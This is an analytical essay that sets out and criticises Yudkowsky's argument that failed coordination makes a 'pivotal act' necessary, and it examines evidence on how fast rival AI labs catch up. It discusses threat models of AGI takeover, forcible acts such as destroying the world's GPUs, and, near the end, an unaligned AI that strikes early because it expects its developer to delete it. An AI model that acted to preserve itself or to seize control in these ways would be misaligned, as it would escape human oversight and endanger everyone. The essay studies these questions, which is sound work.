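# The argument from institutional inadequacy to the necessity of a pivotal act

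## What is a pivotal act, and what are inadequate institutions?

The argument from institutional inadequacy to the necessity of a pivotal act is an argument in AI safety, made chiefly by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The argument is that governments and AI laboratories will not agree in time to stop everyone from building a powerful AI that kills us all, so humanity can survive only if the first team with a powerful AI that it can control uses that AI to stop everyone else.

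### Why one failure would be final

The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and assumes it would soon do so far better. Yudkowsky explains why he thinks AGI would be lethal in the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI has since republished in a revised edition. He argues that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very intelligent AI will not be kind by default, and that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources, improve itself and keep people from interfering. His stock example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has nothing against people, but it could use the atoms in their bodies.

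Alignment is the problem of building an AGI that does not behave like this. Yudkowsky asks for much less than an AI that shares human values, which is one common meaning of the word. He would accept an AGI that performs an enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. In this minimal sense, an aligned AGI carries out its operators' task without killing everyone, and any other AGI is unaligned. Disagreement about moral dilemmas is no objection to his claim that alignment is hard, because he thinks we are failing at a far cruder task.

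He thinks the task is possible. He guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. With a century and unlimited retries, they could write the textbook themselves. He denies, however, that they will get the retries. Engineers usually learn by watching things break, but if an unaligned AGI is strong enough to kill everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it. Experiments on weaker systems help only up to a point, since some faults may first appear when an AI has a real chance to overpower its programmers, a situation no weaker system has faced.

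All of this assumes that one failure would be total, which depends on how much a single AGI could do against a world that resists it. Someone could accept the rest of the essay and still doubt that assumption.

Suppose one laboratory builds an AGI that kills nobody, while a second laboratory is still working on its own and has not solved alignment. Aligning the first AGI in this minimal sense does not stop the second laboratory from building an unaligned one. A pivotal act is supposed to prevent that.

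### A guarded definition

*Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky's article on the explanatory website Arbital, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Such an act either secures a good long-term future for humanity or makes one much more likely. The argument about institutions requires a specific kind of pivotal act, one that stops others from building an unaligned AGI.

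Before November 2021, the word "pivotal" also covered disasters, so an AI destroying humanity counted as a pivotal event. This caused confusion because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it, so the answer to "What is the easiest pivotal act?" changes completely if ways of destroying the world count. On 16 November, an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, restricted the term to good events and put the bad ones under "existential catastrophe".

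The definition is also "guarded", meaning that Yudkowsky expected people to stretch it and wanted to prevent that. He imagines a funder who offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher who would rather write about truck drivers losing their jobs to self-driving vehicles, a paper the researcher knows how to finish. The researcher can always argue that the topic is connected to AI safety, because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and hostile countries are more likely to race each other to AGI. Even if every link holds, the paper is only one small influence among the many things that affect relations between countries, and publishing it leaves the danger from AGI unchanged.

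Arbital illustrates what counts as pivotal by comparing AI research to dealing through a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, with red aces good and black aces fatal. The other cards are lesser AIs, such as chess programs and systems that trade stocks. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some card stops the deal, so knowing that the next dozen cards will be voice assistants is not reassuring. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the dealing continued. A card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be pivotal, and neither would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although Yudkowsky calls the latter highly desirable.

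Two of his examples clarify the distinction. In the first, a limited AI scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each of them about 27 years to think per calendar day. They might still fail to solve alignment, so the act does not save the world by itself. It counts as pivotal because these researchers would not otherwise exist, and because they would have nearly unlimited time to check their work instead of having to rush at the same speed as everyone else. The second example, curing cancer, does not count because, despite its great benefits, it would not change how likely an unaligned AGI is.

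Proving the Riemann Hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics, is on the same list of things that do not count as pivotal acts. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Yudkowsky responded with alarm and called the result the canary that people had named in advance for dangerously advanced AI. The two judgments are compatible because the theorem does nothing to prevent an unaligned AGI, but the ability to prove it is evidence of how close such an AGI may be.

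The concept is strict mainly because it is trivial to make an AI that is safe but useless. Arbital's example is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The hard part of building a limited AI, one that does only a few things, is to name a task that is worth doing and that lets the AI be much safer to build than an unrestricted one. Under a looser definition, nearly any harmless system could count as a contribution.

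People used the term more loosely anyway. Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects to using it for anything that delays AGI by some years or decades. A commenter suggested that a delay qualifies if it comes with a plan to turn the extra time into lasting safety, or if it can last as long as the work requires. This reading seems right, and it fits Arbital's own list of candidates, which includes preventing all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily". Arbital lists a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

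Another commenter wanted to drop the concept because it draws a sharp line through a continuous range of actions and encourages heroics. They argued that nuclear power plants are safe because of many layers of defence, and hardly ever because of one dramatic intervention. The reply was that rules of thumb about complex systems can't establish whether AGI is an exception. That is fair, but arithmetic supports the objection. Forty cards that each raise the chance of a red ace by one percentage point would take it from 50% to 90%, and the definition excludes every one of them. The definition guards well against strained arguments for pet projects, but it gives no reason to think that small steps cannot add up.

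### Inadequate institutions

The first team to build AGI would not need to perform a pivotal act if governments and laboratories could be relied on to work together to stop unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky's pessimism about such cooperation draws on the general theory of institutional failure in his *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which uses examples mainly from medicine, science and finance. Institutions are inadequate in this sense when their incentives leave a known, solvable problem unsolved, although most of the people involved would prefer it solved. This can happen even when nobody is malicious or foolish.

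One cause of inadequacy is that the person who decides is often not the person who benefits. Another is that someone may know the answer but be unable to prove it to the person who decides, like an honest used-car seller whose claims sound the same as a dishonest seller's. Yudkowsky puts most weight on a third cause, bad Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, each person is already making their best move, given what everyone else is doing. A group can be stuck in a bad equilibrium even when a better one exists, because anyone who changes course alone loses by it.

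A toy model from the book shows why one well-meaning person may not be enough. Suppose researchers will take up any project that earns two citations per day of work, and funders will pay for any project that earns them enough prestige per dollar. A project that would save many lives cheaply but bring neither citations nor prestige goes undone. If the funders cared only about saving lives, a single altruistic researcher could do the project with their money. But when both groups have other goals, an altruistic researcher can't find a funder, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher.

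The book's main example is the treatment of newborns whose intestines do not function and who must be fed through a vein. For decades, the fat in the standard American formula came from soybean oil, and many of these babies developed liver disease. A European formula based on fish oil seemed to work much better. In a trial that Yudkowsky cites, 42 babies with liver damage received fish oil; three died and one needed a liver transplant. Of 49 babies on soybean oil, twelve died and six needed transplants. Yet in 2012 only one hospital in the United States, Boston Children's, could provide the fish-oil formula.

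Several kinds of people could have changed this, but in Yudkowsky's telling each stood to lose by trying. A doctor who gave a baby an unapproved product would lose their job, and a hospital that kept such a doctor on would face a lawsuit. A scientist could have proposed a large, conclusive trial, but journals and hiring committees reward discoveries over confirmations, and time spent on failed grant applications would delay tenure. Funders could gain more prestige by supporting other work. Most legislators had nothing personal to gain from changing the rules. Members of the public who understood the chemistry could raise the alarm, but so many people raise alarms that listeners cannot tell which ones deserve attention.

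A later account, Astral Codex Ten's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, shifts much of the blame away from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator. It relies mainly on the recollections of Kathleen Gura, the Boston pharmacist who did most to get the formula approved. The FDA allowed the first emergency import within 48 hours and later paid for a small trial, after other funders had turned down almost twenty proposals from Gura's team, saying everyone knew the fat was not the cause. The trial was too weak to persuade other hospitals, but its results led the Boston doctors to expect that babies in the comparison group of a larger trial would die, so they refused to run one. The manufacturer did not expect to profit from an expensive application for a cheap product that treated a rare disease. It finally applied in 2012, after Gura's team had campaigned in the media,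 and the FDA approved the formula in 2018, though large trials are still lacking.

I would not lean on the death rates, then, but the mechanism survives the correction.

A fixable problem lasted for years although nobody wanted it to. It ended because a few stubborn people kept pushing for fourteen years after the first baby with liver disease recovered. For AGI, the issue is how quickly institutions can correct such failures, because the argument requires them to fail only until rivals build AGI.

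Yudkowsky, who invented the theory, concedes that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism even slightly can produce an inadequacy argument about almost anything. Scientists also sometimes act against their incentives. When many published findings in psychology and other fields failed to hold up, a large group of researchers challenged the bad habits responsible, on their own time and before any major funder stepped in. The race to AGI does resemble a bad equilibrium, since a laboratory that stops alone gives up its lead and leaves the danger in place. But the example of babies' formula doesn't show whether governments and laboratories are in fact stuck in one.

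### From Arbital to *AGI Ruin*

Raemon dates the Arbital page to 2015 but began to hear people discuss the term "pivotal act" only in 2020. *Inadequate Equilibria* came out in 2017. In September 2021 Yudkowsky began a long series of chatroom conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and others joined later. MIRI published the logs almost unedited, and the term spread with them.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized the argument before its best-known statement, *AGI Ruin*, appeared. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, published in April 2022, he reported that people he knew were arguing, sometimes jokingly and sometimes seriously, that an aligned AGI team should shut down all other AGI projects by force. He thought their reasoning was flawed and the intention itself was harmful. In June 2022, *AGI Ruin* argued that survival requires a pivotal act, and used destroying the world's AI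 chips as a rough measure of the power needed. The same month, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through many separate acts.

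## How does the argument run, step by step?

Yudkowsky made the argument in pieces. Most of it is in points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, and a shorter version opens his conversation with Richard Ngo on 5 September 2021, nine months earlier. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. A single unaligned AGI could kill everyone.
2. Within months or a few years of the first AGI, several other groups will be able to build one (the catch-up premise).
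3. Governments and laboratories will not stop those groups by agreement in time (the coordination premise).
4. Nothing that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do would stop them either (the no-weak-act premise).
5. A powerful aligned AGI could stop them.

If all five are true, humanity survives only if someone uses a powerful aligned AGI to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. This leaves open who that someone is. The conclusion about the first team needs one more premise:

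6. Only the first team to build AGI can act in time.

### Where the premises come from

When Ngo and Yudkowsky began their talks, Yudkowsky described an AGI with something like a dial. Whoever has the AGI can make it more capable by giving it more computing power, and turning it up far enough destroys the world. The first few groups to build one could therefore survive for a while by not turning it up. He thought this period would last between three months and two years in the best case, before too many groups had the code.

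The catch-up premise is that this period will be short. *AGI Ruin* says that two years after the leader can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to, because GPUs, the chips that train AI, are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. In a chat with anonymous invitees in early September 2021, Yudkowsky sketched how this might happen. DeepMind builds AGI first, and someone else follows within a year. If the second group is Anthropic, it might hold back too. But two years later the technology starts to reach Facebook AI Research (Meta's laboratory), hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal the code from one another. Even if China and Russia sensibly refuse to run a stolen copy, France might give a copy to three French companies, and then everybody dies.

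The argument has a gap here, because groups that can build an unaligned AGI might not build one. An invitee asked Yudkowsky why anybody would make an unaligned AGI if nobody wants one. He answered that many groups would do it by mistake, because they think AGI would be exciting or profitable and don't expect it to destroy the world. The more groups there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. If five rivals each have an 80% chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is only about 33%. With ten rivals it is about 11%. Their decisions might not be independent, though, since one alarming accident could make all of them cautious at once.

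The coordination premise also comes from point 4 of *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky argues that even if all the powerful actors refrained from building AGI, this would only postpone the deadline, unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide.

Points 5 and 7 contain the no-weak-act premise. A weak act is a would-be pivotal act that needs only a passively safe AI, meaning one that is safe because it is too weak to do great harm. Yudkowsky thinks no such act exists. He argues that if people could stop AGI without a powerful AI, they could do it now. If they can't, they need an AI that can work out what they could not, and he thinks an AI that capable would no longer be too weak to do great harm.

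Point 6 is the premise that a powerful aligned AGI could perform a pivotal act. The only such act Yudkowsky describes is destroying all the world's GPUs, which he did not publicly advocate. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind that would be easier to align, but he did not name it, so readers have to take the premise partly on trust.

The first four premises are meant to show that only a powerful aligned AGI could save us, and the fifth is that such an AGI would be enough. If the first four were true and the fifth were false, nothing would save us.

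### An argument by elimination

The argument works by ruling out alternatives, so it depends on a complete list of them, and at least one is missing. The first team could solve alignment and give the method to everyone. If the method takes little extra time or money and every rival uses it, nobody builds an unaligned AGI and nobody has to be stopped. Judging from his sketch of the French companies, Yudkowsky might reply that every group would have to use the method properly, including groups that are in a hurry or see no danger. That worry is reasonable, but it depends on how much extra time and money the method takes, which none of the six premises addresses.

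In the conversation of 5 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky briefly discussed Ngo's broader complaint that talk of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". If we assume that the world ends unless someone names a specific act that saves it, we give no weight to vague or unforeseen ways of surviving. Yudkowsky answered that many people are optimistic because they think less dangerous uses of AGI could save the world, and that he disagreed with them on exactly this point. Ngo agreed to use the framing for the time being.

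Asking "what would you actually do with the AI?" is a good way to expose plans that would accomplish nothing. But failing to think of an alternative is weaker evidence than showing that none exists. Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He told Ngo that our last hope is that the future is often surprising, and that we should stay open to a "miracle", his word for a welcome development that his model does not predict, though he refuses to count on any particular one.

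### Who has to act?

Premise 6 goes further than what Yudkowsky wrote. His opening statement to Ngo refers to the "first actor or actors" to build AGI, and *AGI Ruin* says the act must happen while the number of actors with AGI is "few or one". If the safe period lasts two years and a second team catches up after three months, that team still has 21 months to act, alone or with the leader. The texts support a conclusion about the first few teams. Narrowing it to the first team would require showing that the period is much shorter than two years, or that later teams could not do what the first one could.

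Yudkowsky also encouraged the leaders to work together. After Andrew Critch reminded him that gloom about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, he added a preface to the published chat. He wrote there that at least some of the top people at laboratories such as DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. He advised anyone who felt the same way to consider joining whoever was in front, and not to be too picky. His gloom was about what happens once the technology has spread beyond these groups.

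### Three meanings of "must"

People who say that the first team "must" perform a pivotal act may mean that the act is necessary for survival, that the team ought to do it, or that a laboratory should start planning for it today. These claims need different support, and people can easily shift from one to another without noticing.

The six premises support only the claim that the act is necessary: if nobody performs it, everyone dies. They don't show that anyone will manage it, and Yudkowsky thought we were far from being able to. But he objected when Ngo summarized him as saying that our alignment techniques "will not be good enough", because he thought that would amount to lying down and dying. He wanted Ngo to say instead that we are not on course to have good enough techniques, which leaves room to change course.

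Whether the team should act depends on its chance of success and on what would happen if it did nothing. If only human survival is at stake, the team should act only if survival is more likely with the attempt than without it. Someone who is certain of the first four premises thinks the chance of survival without the attempt is zero, so even a very risky attempt is worth making. But if a team is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, it should be only about 66% sure that all four are true. If humanity would survive whenever at least one of them is false, doing nothing gives about a 34% chance of survival. A team that thinks its AGI has a 20% chance of being aligned would then lower the chance of survival by using it.

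These numbers are only illustrative, and the second assumption is optimistic, because humanity could die even if one of the premises is false. But they show how a failed attempt can be worse than no attempt. An AGI that turns out to be unaligned kills everyone, even if rivals would have held back or governments would have stepped in. If the premises are all true, failure still takes away whatever time was left, and Yudkowsky says in the preface that it is better for the world to end a year from now than immediately.

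A failure that killed nobody could also do harm. *AGI Ruin* notes that a team would not get a thousand failed tries at destroying GPUs, because people would notice. Governments that noticed might seize the laboratory or start their own crash programme, and either could make a later agreement harder to reach.

Whether to plan a pivotal act is also a separate question, because plans have effects long before anyone has an AGI. Critch's objection that the intention itself is harmful could be right even if the act were necessary. Conversely, a laboratory might have good reason to prepare while doubting that it should ever go ahead, because it can still decline later and couldn't make up the time lost by waiting.

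Some of Yudkowsky's requests in 2021 were for preparation of this kind. In the same chat, he said he wished DeepMind would let researchers keep their discoveries secret, even from most colleagues, without losing pay or promotion. If a laboratory kept publishing until AGI was obviously months away, almost everything a rival needed would already be public, and the rival would need only about three more months. Secrecy would protect the leader's head start, however the leader meant to use it. It would also make it harder for laboratories to check on each other, which is a drawback if an agreement is possible.

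### Is the problem technical or political?

So far institutional failure has been one premise among several. One of the anonymous invitees came close to asking Yudkowsky how much the argument depends on it, by asking whether he was gloomy mainly because of technical difficulties or social ones.

"Technical difficulties," he replied. He thought everybody would still die even if the social situation were vastly better, because a handful of cooperating projects could not prevent someone else from building AGI three months or two years later. A handful of major governments could not prevent it either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

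The questioner said this sounded like a large-scale coordination problem, since humanity was failing to agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't been considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only in a single hidden base, but he thought Earth would never do that. He said that given any remotely plausible level of cooperation, we have a technical problem.

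The questioner is right about the logic. We die only if we have neither a complete enough agreement nor a good enough alignment method in the hands of a team that could use it to stop the others. Yudkowsky takes the lack of an agreement as given and blames the lack of a method, but someone who took the state of alignment research as given could just as well blame politics. Calling the problem technical leaves the coordination premise in the argument but makes people less likely to question it.

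His answer shows that the coordination premise has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, governments and laboratories will not agree to stop the groups that are catching up. On the strong reading, even an agreement wouldn't be enough unless they were prepared to go to war.

The weak reading is a prediction about politics, so the theory of inadequate institutions is relevant to it. If the incentives that kept babies on the wrong formula are typical, we should expect governments to be slow here too. The strong reading is mostly a claim about technology, that chips are so common and algorithms improve so quickly that small groups outside the agreement would build AGI anyway. This could be true even if the American and Chinese governments worked perfectly. A signed treaty would therefore refute only the weak reading. A reliable way to control the world's chips would count against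 the strong reading, but it would tell us little about the weak one.

Yudkowsky admits that a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software would work, so he has to argue that the world won't agree to one. He also has to argue that cooperation among a few leading laboratories, which he admits might happen, wouldn't be enough. He raised both kinds of objection in his discussion with Ngo on 8 September. Ngo suggested monitoring all potential AGI projects closely enough for the United States and China to work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky replied that such monitoring was either politically infeasible or, at a feasible level, too weak to prevent disaster once the know-how had spread.

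A single agreement that is both achievable and sufficient would therefore make the coordination premise false. Showing that every realistic agreement is imperfect does not rule this out, because an imperfect agreement could still be sufficient.

Whether an agreement is sufficient also depends on how long alignment takes to solve. An agreement that holds for ten years is enough if researchers can solve alignment in that time, but only delays catastrophe if they can't. When an invitee proposed stirring up public fear of AI research to slow it down, Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months or two years would be for, "if we all die at the end". Someone more hopeful about alignment would value the same delay much more. The technical and political parts of the argument are therefore hard to separate, and pessimism about one makes the other look worse.

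In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky considered a case where he thought agreement could work for a while. He imagined an AGI more like a nuclear weapon, in that nobody would be tempted to turn it up and everyone would know which settings were fatal. If governments controlled all the chips for training AI and there were no more public GPU farms, he accepted that the great powers could keep this AGI locked up for seven years, even while better software cut the hardware it needed by a factor of 44. He usually allowed only two years. He thought the trouble with real AGI is that it produces more wealth the further you turn it up, until at some unmarked point it kills you. This suggests that his strong reading is partly about temptation, and so less purely technical than it first looks.

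On 14 September, Yudkowsky gave two estimates that best show how much he thought depended on rivals. He and Ngo considered a world in which only two centralized actors could ever build AGI. Yudkowsky said we would be vastly safer there, but with no more than a 50% chance of survival. If the US government were a decade ahead of everyone else, he said, we would again be vastly safer, but our chance of survival would not be close to 50%. Earlier that day he had put the chance that a miracle saves us in the real world below 10%. So by his estimates, removing almost all the rivals would help enormously but still leave humanity with even odds at best. The main remaining danger would be that those who had AGI could not align it.

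This may be why Ngo and Yudkowsky spent most of their time on how AIs think. On 8 September Ngo told Yudkowsky that they probably disagreed about geopolitics as well, but that he, and probably Yudkowsky, had a comparative advantage in understanding cognition. He also found geopolitics more sensitive to discuss in public. As a result, they left the coordination premise largely unsettled.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, moderated the talks. At the end of the later conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he named two big points of disagreement. One was whether deep, general ability would take AI quickly from harmless to dangerous. The other was how easily politics, or AI that was still harmless, could end the danger. Ngo said his next step was probably to come up with some concrete plans for governing AI that excited him, which he expected to take quite a long time.

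## How soon could rivals catch up, and would one unaligned AGI be enough?

Yudkowsky guesses that the first groups with an AGI have three months to two years before it spreads too far, and that five rivals can destroy the world two years after the leader can. Nobody can check these figures directly until somebody builds an AI that dangerous. But AI laboratories have been catching up with one another for years, and several organisations now measure how long this takes.

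### How a lead leaks away

Yudkowsky thought researchers' incentives were much of the reason rivals could catch up. A researcher with a new result can keep quiet about it, or the laboratory can announce it, publish a paper explaining it, release the code, or release the finished model. Each successive option saves rivals more time and earns the researcher more prestige. Secrets also leak from inside companies. If 150 employees knew an idea, he expected some of them to chat about it with outsiders over a beer. He also expected people of doubtful loyalty to copy the code once a crisis was visibly under way.

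Companies now routinely take the last step on that scale. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. In July 2026 one of them, Moonshot, announced a very large model, Kimi K3, and planned to publish its weights within two weeks. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy relies on a few companies controlling the powerful models, and that a release like this one removes that control.

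Rivals can also take what a leader does not publish. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires only access to the stronger model, not a break-in. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #192* that OpenAI had to fix a flaw in its customer interface as part of a continuing fight against fraudulent distillation. But a distilled model may not match the original equally well in every area. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be why K3 is so much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

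Old-fashioned spying is also a risk. According to Zvi's *AI #190*, OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug, and friendly hackers got into Anthropic's internal chat system through flaws in other companies' software. Reading a company's messages falls far short of copying its model weights, but Yudkowsky's argument depends on these two laboratories, among others, keeping a secret for up to two years.

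### Leads of weeks, lags of months

The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a seven-point lead amounts to about six months of progress.

GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from March 2023, and no model has come close to that since. Epoch AI counts 17 later leaders up to June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that by 19 November 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's recently released Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

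The seven-week figure makes the race look closer than it is, because the model that takes first place often comes from the company that already held it. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then lost first place to OpenAI's o1, which led for another 98, so OpenAI had the best model for over six months.

A better test of the catch-up premise is to pick a level of ability and count how many other developers reach it. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. In Epoch AI's data, Google DeepMind passed its score in November, Anthropic in February 2026, and Z.ai, Meta and Moonshot in April. Five other developers had caught up in under nine months, while Yudkowsky allowed two years. The scores have error margins of several points, so one or two of the five may have been slightly behind, but they would need to be very far behind for the catch-up to take two years.

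Models with public weights matter most here, because once somebody publishes a model, anyone with enough computing power can run it. Between January and May 2026, the best of these models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, or six months on a stricter test of what counts as catching up. The average gap had grown slightly, from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI warns that these estimates may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their makers could not tune for, and the leading laboratories do not always release their strongest models.

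Government testers mostly find longer lags. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was longer when a model had to carry out a whole attack instead of solving one narrow problem. Clark thinks this is because open models generalise a little less well than their benchmark scores suggest.

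Kimi K3 shows how far impressions and measurements can differ. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Moonshot announced K3 about ten weeks later, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited it as a sign that Chinese models were advancing astonishingly fast. Moonshot's own results put K3 just behind the best American models. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than them at hacking. In November, five months after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Zvi wrote that there was still no open model in its class.

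Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. These estimates differ on whether the gap is widening or closing, but all fall within Yudkowsky's range of three months to two years.

### Cheaper to follow, dearer to lead

The cost of building leading AI models is rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that training xAI's Grok 4, released 28 months later, took 24 times as many, although it labels the Grok 4 figure speculative. Anthropic recently borrowed $63 billion in a single deal for chips. Very few organisations can spend on this scale, so the number of groups that could be *first* to build AGI is probably shrinking.

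Matching an AI system that already exists takes much less computing than building the first one did. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4's score 21 months later with less than a sixth of the computing. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within a fraction of a point of GPT-5's score after eight and a half months, with about a seventh of the computing, if Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5 is right. The first pair implies that the computing needed for a fixed ability halves about every eight months, and the second implies about every three. Both rates are faster than the one Yudkowsky used in 2021, a 44-fold saving over seven years, or a halving about every 15 months. Two pairs of models are thin evidence for a trend, and some of the saving may come from distillation, but distillation would also help a rival catch up to an AGI.

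The catch-up premise concerns a fixed level of capability, the level at which an AI becomes able to kill everyone. If the first AGI to reach it needs all of the leader's computers, a rival with a tenth as many has to wait for the computing requirement to halve a little over three times. Without new or cheaper chips, this takes ten months at the faster rate and a bit over two years at the slower one. A group with a thousandth as many computers would wait between two and a half and seven years.

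So the record supports Yudkowsky on large rivals, but hobbyists would take longer than he predicts if they had to train an AGI themselves. They could meet his timeline only if somebody published or leaked the weights and they could afford to run the model. Training an AGI and running a leaked or published one both require a lot of advanced chips at some point, which is why people so often propose the chip supply chain as a point of control.

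This evidence comes from a period in which people did most of the research. If the leader's AI starts to speed up AI research, the same lag in months could mean a much larger gap in capability. A rival seven months behind is about eight points behind at today's pace. If the leader were improving five times as fast, a seven-month lag would be a gap of 41 points, far more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The rival would still reach the lethal level seven months after the leader, so the catch-up premise would still hold, but much stronger AIs would already exist by then.

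Rivals may get the speed-up too. Clark describes Kimi K3 writing a compiler, a tool that turns code into instructions for AI chips, that roughly matched or beat the standard ones in Moonshot's tests. K3 also designed a small chip in 48 hours without help. Anyone who stole the weights of a model that can do AI research would get that ability too.

### One careless developer among several

If each of *n* developers independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five developers and a 20% risk each, that chance is 33%, as in the earlier example. At that risk, it falls below one half with the fourth developer. Yudkowsky's scenario also fails at the fourth group, since he imagined that even if the first three held back, "the 4th party will go for it".

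The result depends heavily on *p*. If each developer has a 2% risk, the chance of survival is about 90% with five developers and doesn't fall below one half until there are 35. The result also depends on the risks being equal and independent, and they are probably neither.

| Five developers | Chance that nobody causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 20% risk each, independent | 33% |
| 2% risk each, independent | 90% |
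| Even odds that alignment is hard (38% risk each) or easy (2% each) | 50% |
| 20% chance that every developer's method fails, 80% chance that every method works | 80% |
| First developer has a 20% risk, the other four copy its method and have 2% each | 74% |
| As above, but only two of the four copy it and the other two have 20% each | 49% |
| Four careful developers with 2% each, one reckless developer with 60% | 37% |

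In the third and fourth rows, each developer's overall risk is still 20%, but survival is more likely than in the first row. Developers who use similar methods tend to succeed or fail together, so extra developers add less danger. In the fourth row, the extreme case, they add none, because if the first AGI is safe, all the others will be too. Stopping them would then achieve nothing. A pivotal act is most useful when rivals are likely to fail in ways that the first team did not.

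Copying helps a great deal, but only if nearly everyone does it. The last row is closest to what worries Yudkowsky. The average risk there is under 14%, lower than in the first row, but one reckless developer cancels most of the risk reduction from the other four. Recklessness may also be more common among those who press ahead, because careful groups hold back or take their time.

The total risk grows over time because each developer keeps building new AIs. If a 2% risk came with each new leading model instead of each developer, the 17 leading models that followed GPT-4 would have brought the chance of survival down to 71% in a little over two years. Those models were too weak to kill everyone. But for any fixed risk per model, however small, survival becomes unlikely if the world keeps building them for long enough. To prevent this, the risk per model has to keep falling or developers have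 to stop building them.

### Could aligned AIs defend the world?

In the formula, every unaligned AGI is fatal. If the world's defences would instead stop nine out of ten, a developer with a 20% chance of building an unaligned AGI would have only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of surviving five such developers would rise from 33% to 90% without any of them becoming more careful.

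The best alternative to disabling rivals is to use the first AGI, if it is aligned, to defend against later, unaligned ones. Its operators could use it to find and repair the weaknesses that an unaligned AGI would exploit. They could threaten to punish reckless developers. They could also use it to build better successors, so that their lead grows and any later unaligned AGI is outmatched from the start.

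Some of the usual arguments for the danger of AGI look weaker once aligned AIs exist. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber us and control more resources, and could then defeat us if they acted together. That is a good reply to anyone who finds superintelligence far-fetched. But the number of AIs would depend on chips, and an unaligned AGI that arrived later would presumably start with far fewer chips than the aligned AIs already had.

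The first unaligned AGI might also be too weak to win a conflict with humanity. The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why it might act anyway. It might overestimate its chances, or have some goal short of taking over the world. Or it might expect its developer to delete it soon, which would make even a small chance of success better than waiting. The author thinks it plausible that the early threats will be about as strong as humanity or weaker. If so, people would get some warning, and perhaps some practice. However, the AIs we caught would be the ones that acted too early, and beating them would be little evidence that we could beat one that waited.

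In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that even powerful good AGIs would often fail to protect us. He gives four reasons: attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, the defenders may lack resources, and they may have to prevent some bad AGIs from ever existing, because fighting them afterwards would be too late. He doubts that the usual remedies of better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society would be enough.

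Computer security offers the best evidence so far for his first reason, much of it from 2026. AI is good at finding flaws, which helps whoever uses it first. One group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser in six days and reported it for a $250,000 reward. Zvi writes that friendly hackers like these carried out most of the autumn's important hacks, so there had not been major damage, but he thinks this luck will run out.

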